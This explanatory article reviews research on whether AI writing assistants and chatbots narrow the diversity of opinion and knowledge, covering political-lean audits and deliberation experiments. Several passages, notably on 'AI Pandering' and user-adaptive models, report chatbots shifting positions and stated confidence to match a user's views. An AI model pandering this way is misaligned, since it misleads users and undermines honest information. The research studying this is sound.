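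If neutral essays replace essays for and against a claim, expressed opinions vary less. But participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no strong view may have been more willing to let it write for them, in which case their essays would have been more neutral even without it.

The researchers also studied peer reviews for ICLR, a major machine learning conference. An earlier analysis had classified 21% of its 2026 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the human and AI-generated reviews of about 9,000 papers that had received both. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Neither finding shows whether reviewers' scores had moved closer together.

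### The range of claims that people can find

Even people who never write with AI may see a narrower range of information if they use it to look things up. Some researchers fear a "knowledge collapse", in which people increasingly get information from AI systems that pass on a shrinking part of what humanity knows.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 AI systems for signs of this. They asked each system about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They then used software to split the answers into about 70 million claims and group the claims that meant the same thing.

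To measure diversity, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same diversity. Two claims that each appear half the time give a diversity of 2, but if one appears 90% of the time and the other 10%, the diversity is about 1.4.

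Every system scored below a web search, which the researchers represented by up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic. The search averaged 3,110 and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, which makes the search 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, or GPT-5 15.7% less diverse than the search. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results were a less complete sample of what the web contains.

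Diversity nevertheless increased in successive versions of most models, though not Alibaba's Qwen, with especially large gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Systems that drew on web pages before answering produced more varied claims, but Wright and colleagues warn that this advantage could disappear if AI-generated text fills the web. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text.

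Variety was also uneven across cultures. For five of the eight countries whose Wikipedia pages the team compared, the models' claims reflected the English-language pages significantly more than the local-language ones. The reverse was not true for any country. All the prompts were in English, so the result may not apply to people who ask in other languages.

These figures describe what is available, but few people open 40 search results or ask a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways. Someone who used to read only the first result might see a wider range of claims in a chatbot's answer. The total also includes false claims, so a higher score isn't always better.

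### Why similar texts need not mean similar beliefs

Some of these texts hardly involve belief, and two people who both write about a storm at sea have not come to agree about anything. When a text does express an opinion, that opinion may come partly from the assistant. The assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' study shifted what people wrote more than what they believed.

Suppose the five people from the first section, with opinions at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each use an assistant that moves the position in their essay halfway towards 5. The essays' positions would be 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, with a standard deviation of 1.41. If the writers' own opinions didn't change, their standard deviation would still be 2.83. A researcher who measured only the essays could wrongly conclude that the spread of opinion had halved.

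Embedding scores also don't measure agreement. Essays for and against self-driving cars may score as highly similar because they discuss the same accidents, costs and laws in much the same words. Essays that reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons may score as quite different. Opinions could therefore converge without any rise in similarity scores.

Abdulhai and colleagues used questionnaires to ask people about their attitudes towards language models, their creativity and how well the essays matched their own voice. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and sounded less like them, yet they were about as satisfied with the results as people who had written unaided. These answers can't show whether the people who submitted neutral essays had become neutral themselves. Finding that out would require asking them what they think about the essay topic.

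## Do the models lean the same way, and do their users' opinions converge?

If the leading models all lean the same way, they pull their users' opinions in the same direction. But if the models lean in different directions, or towards each user's existing views, users' opinions may stay as far apart or move further apart. Researchers have often tested the models' answers on politics but have rarely measured the spread of users' opinions.

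The models' lean is also politically disputed, especially in the United States. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, told Fox News that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, agree that chatbots have historically skewed liberal, but warn that political pressure to make them more conservative would undermine trust.

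### How researchers measure lean

The simplest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a political questionnaire. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites an audit that used the Political Compass, an online test that places people on a left–right axis and an authoritarian–libertarian axis. The audit found that 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. In another audit the paper cites, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

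Few users ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so other researchers score written answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model's multiple-choice and written answers fell on the same side of an issue in only 71% of matched cases. Written answers are also hard to score. The team used three language models to judge whether each answer was for, against or neutral. On answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, any two judges agreed only 40% to 58% of the time.

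A third method is to ask readers, as Andrew Hall and two coauthors did when they had Americans rate chatbots' answers. Republicans and Democrats alike perceived a left-leaning slant in the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral. Ratings measure only the slant that readers notice, and most people in the first co-writing experiment did not notice their assistant's bias.

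These methods also define neutral differently. With a questionnaire, a model is compared with the middle of a scale; with a referendum, it is compared with voters; and readers compare it with their own idea of balance. So the same model can be left of centre by one method and moderate by another without either result being wrong.

Timoneda argues that a single score misses too much, because a system may answer some users and refuse others. He ran 7,500 conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. His scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through small talk. Each then asked about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or pineapple on pizza, and pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted a reply that took no position as a refusal.

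On abortion, GPT took a position and matched it to the user's. Google's Gemma declined to take a position with any user. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users, though it didn't agree with them, and with almost no other users. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position regardless of the user. It is therefore more plausible that models move users toward the same view on questions that developers treat as settled than on questions like abortion.

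### What companies and the US government have done

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, emphasizing one side, and refusing without a good reason.

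The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal prompts distorted answers more than charged conservative prompts did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't measure how often political answers are biased. GPT-5 also graded its own answers.

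Anthropic tests whether models are even-handed by giving them pairs of opposing requests and checking whether they answer both equally well. One pair, described in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then that the law weakens it. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

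The grader was a Claude model, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

A model could score highly on even-handedness in this sense by arguing equally well for whichever side a user requests. Its users could still hear different things, with each getting the case they already favoured.

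Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it calls "woke AI". In July 2025 the president signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". The New Republic reports that Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta the same month because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Although the order applies only to federal purchases, a company that sells to the government may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

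### A simulation in which users converge

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, published evidence of convergence in March 2026. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he reported that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All of them moved people away from the most extreme positions. For example, Grok moved most users to the right but moved hardline conservatives towards the centre.

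The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that the chatbots discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, with simulated users rather than real people. Half of the simulated users had personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and the other half had no political background. Burn-Murdoch matched simulated users with chatbots using polling data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

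In UnHerd (2026), the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch objected that the simulation assumed its users would be persuaded. By his account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final position as follows:

new position = 0.8 × old position + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Rosen-Birch points out that the 20% weight has no basis in the persuasion experiments that Burn-Murdoch cited, which tested models instructed to persuade real people. The formula also makes convergence almost inevitable. If everyone gets the same answer, the gap between any two users shrinks to 80% of its original size. If the answers are half as far apart as the users, it shrinks to 90%. The gap can grow only if the chatbots' answers are further apart than the users were.

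Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That criticism seems too strong, because Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners still moved towards the centre when the chatbots knew their leanings. His analysis is useful evidence that the chatbots' answers are more moderate than many people's opinions, but it can't show how people respond to those answers.

The difference between Grok and the other chatbots also affects whether users' opinions converge. If the five people in the first section's example split between a model at 4 and a model at 6, and each kept returning to the same model, each group would end up sharing one opinion, two points from the other group's.

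### Models that adapt to the user

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested how much a model's position depends on who is asking. They asked ten models questions on ten contentious topics, using material from the United States, Britain and Australia. Some questions came in two versions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". This change alone reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

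The researchers also gave models short biographies of the user. The user's stated ideology affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education. On a five-point scale, the gap between the answers for liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Burn-Murdoch. Suppose a liberal and a conservative are two points apart on an issue, and a model gives them answers 0.7 points apart. The model has adapted to each of them, but its answers are still closer together than their views are. If both moved towards the answer they received, the gap between them would shrink. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test how the answers affect users, and don't claim that chatbots divide people less or more than social media does.

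Longer conversations may leave less room for moderation. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, from a far-right populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in three tones of voice. The model discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, and the researchers ran each combination of persona and tone 100 times. The simulated users never stated their ideology outright, but they argued for their views and tried to persuade the chatbot.

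The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to *AI Pandering*. The news sources they recommended and the confidence they expressed in the same facts also varied by persona. The effect was strongest for the most extreme personas, the reverse of the moderating pattern in the Financial Times simulation.

Some of this agreement may have been justified. The mainstream liberal persona held that medical professionals and regulators should determine whether vaccines are safe, and a chatbot that followed expert opinion would agree no matter who said it. But following expert opinion can't explain why a chatbot's confidence in the same fact depended on the user. A more serious limitation is that the personas had instructions to persuade the chatbot. Someone who asks one question about vaccines puts much less pressure on it.

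Models can also adapt more to one side than the other. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, ran almost 150,000 simulated debates with four open-weight models. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because the state has grown too large. Earlier work by Törnberg and Schimmel, which Timoneda describes, found that models accommodated conservatives more. The two results measure different things. A model that starts on the left has further to move when it adapts to a conservative user, even if it accepts fewer of that user's arguments.

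### A test with real people

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the spread of real people's opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Its benchmark was the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, a representative group of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then state their opinions again.

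The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls. About half were about tax, benefits, voting and climate policy, and the rest were about how AI chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, while a control group talked to it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Conversations on the policy topics lasted ten minutes on average.

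Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, on both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues consider this a good sign, because people in a deliberative poll change their minds after hearing balanced information and opposing views. They caution that the match doesn't prove that opinions changed through a similar process.

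The six models did not differ significantly in how they moved opinion. This is consistent with different companies' models shifting users' views in the same direction, but the test could easily have missed moderate differences. The participants were divided among the models and 12 topics, so only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model.

The deliberative polls had reduced the standard deviation of opinion by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The rise was statistically significant compared with the same people's earlier answers, but not compared with the change in the control group (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence that the conversations spread opinion out, but it makes a substantial narrowing unlikely, at least after a single conversation.

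The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but grew by 0.03 in the chatbot experiment, a change indistinguishable from zero. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatbots did bring opposing camps closer together, but they defined the camps by which way people leaned on each task, and many of the tasks weren't political.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots did not reduce the spread, since a person with opposing views is less likely than a chatbot to tell someone what they want to hear. They did not test this, and there may be a simpler explanation. People who started out agreeing may have moved apart because each had a separate conversation, a possibility that the voice experiment on feminism did not rule out either. If a group's standard deviation is 2.8 and everyone's view shifts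 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.8, the group's standard deviation rises to about 2.9, even without sycophancy.

### What one conversation can show

Hewitt and colleagues' experiment is a sound test of how one conversation immediately affects the spread of opinion, but longer use could have a different effect. Over many conversations, the random part of people's shifts might cancel out while a small common pull accumulated. Alternatively, a chatbot that remembered its user might adapt to them more closely each time, which would weaken the common pull.

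Outside an experiment, people also choose their own chatbot and questions, and many may hardly discuss politics with one. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will struggle to change public opinion durably on a large scale.

The comparison with a chat about travel doesn't measure how a chatbot's effect differs from that of whatever people would have done instead. In daily life, a conversation with a chatbot may replace a web search, an argument with a relative or half an hour on social media. If that activity would have driven people further apart, a chatbot that left their opinions unchanged would still leave the population less divided than the activity would have.

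### Would convergence be bad?

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks chatbots could improve public opinion by bringing it closer to what experts believe. He calls this "technocratising", a term that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models are shifting it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his argument that this might last because companies that want to sell expert-level intelligence have a commercial reason to avoid partisan or false answers, which could also damage their reputations and expose them to lawsuits.

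Williams also thinks chatbots have advantages over human experts. They can answer each person's particular question, respond patiently to doubts and explain an expert view without condescension. But he concedes that experts are often biased and wrong, and that relying on chatbots might reduce the diversity of ideas in society, as Hvylya reports.

Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who compares chatbots to American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three news programmes. Matthews writes in *Pro-social media* that this gave Americans a shared but limited and slanted picture of the world. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, the same opinions were acceptable on air.

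It matters what people converge on. If more people accept that vaccines do not cause autism, fewer people are wrong. But people who agree on all the medical facts about abortion can still disagree about what the law should be, and no expert consensus can settle that.

Even on factual questions, a shared source can leave a group worse informed while making each member better informed. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, and each is typically wrong by 10 units. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the average of the 100 estimates is typically wrong by only 1. More generally, if n people each have a typical error of s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then:

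typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Now suppose that everyone consults the same model. It halves their individual errors to 5 but raises the correlation between those errors to 0.5. The typical error of the average becomes 3.6, so each person is more accurate than before, but the group's average is less accurate. The outcome depends on where people got their information before. If they had all watched the same news programme, and their errors already had a correlation of 0.5, the model would cut the error of the average from 7.1 to 3.6.

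A shared source also gives power to whoever controls it. Roper objects that chatbots replace media owners with technology owners who have even less interest in challenging the powerful. These owners have considerable control because a model's political behaviour is easy to change. Elbouanani and colleagues largely erased or reversed their models' preference for left-leaning users by training them further on different political texts. They used matched sets of 52,304 articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's rival online encyclopedia.

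Companies can make such changes without telling users. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the older one accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer one accommodated only conservatives. A user who talked to only one version, and never posed as someone with different politics, could not have discovered this.
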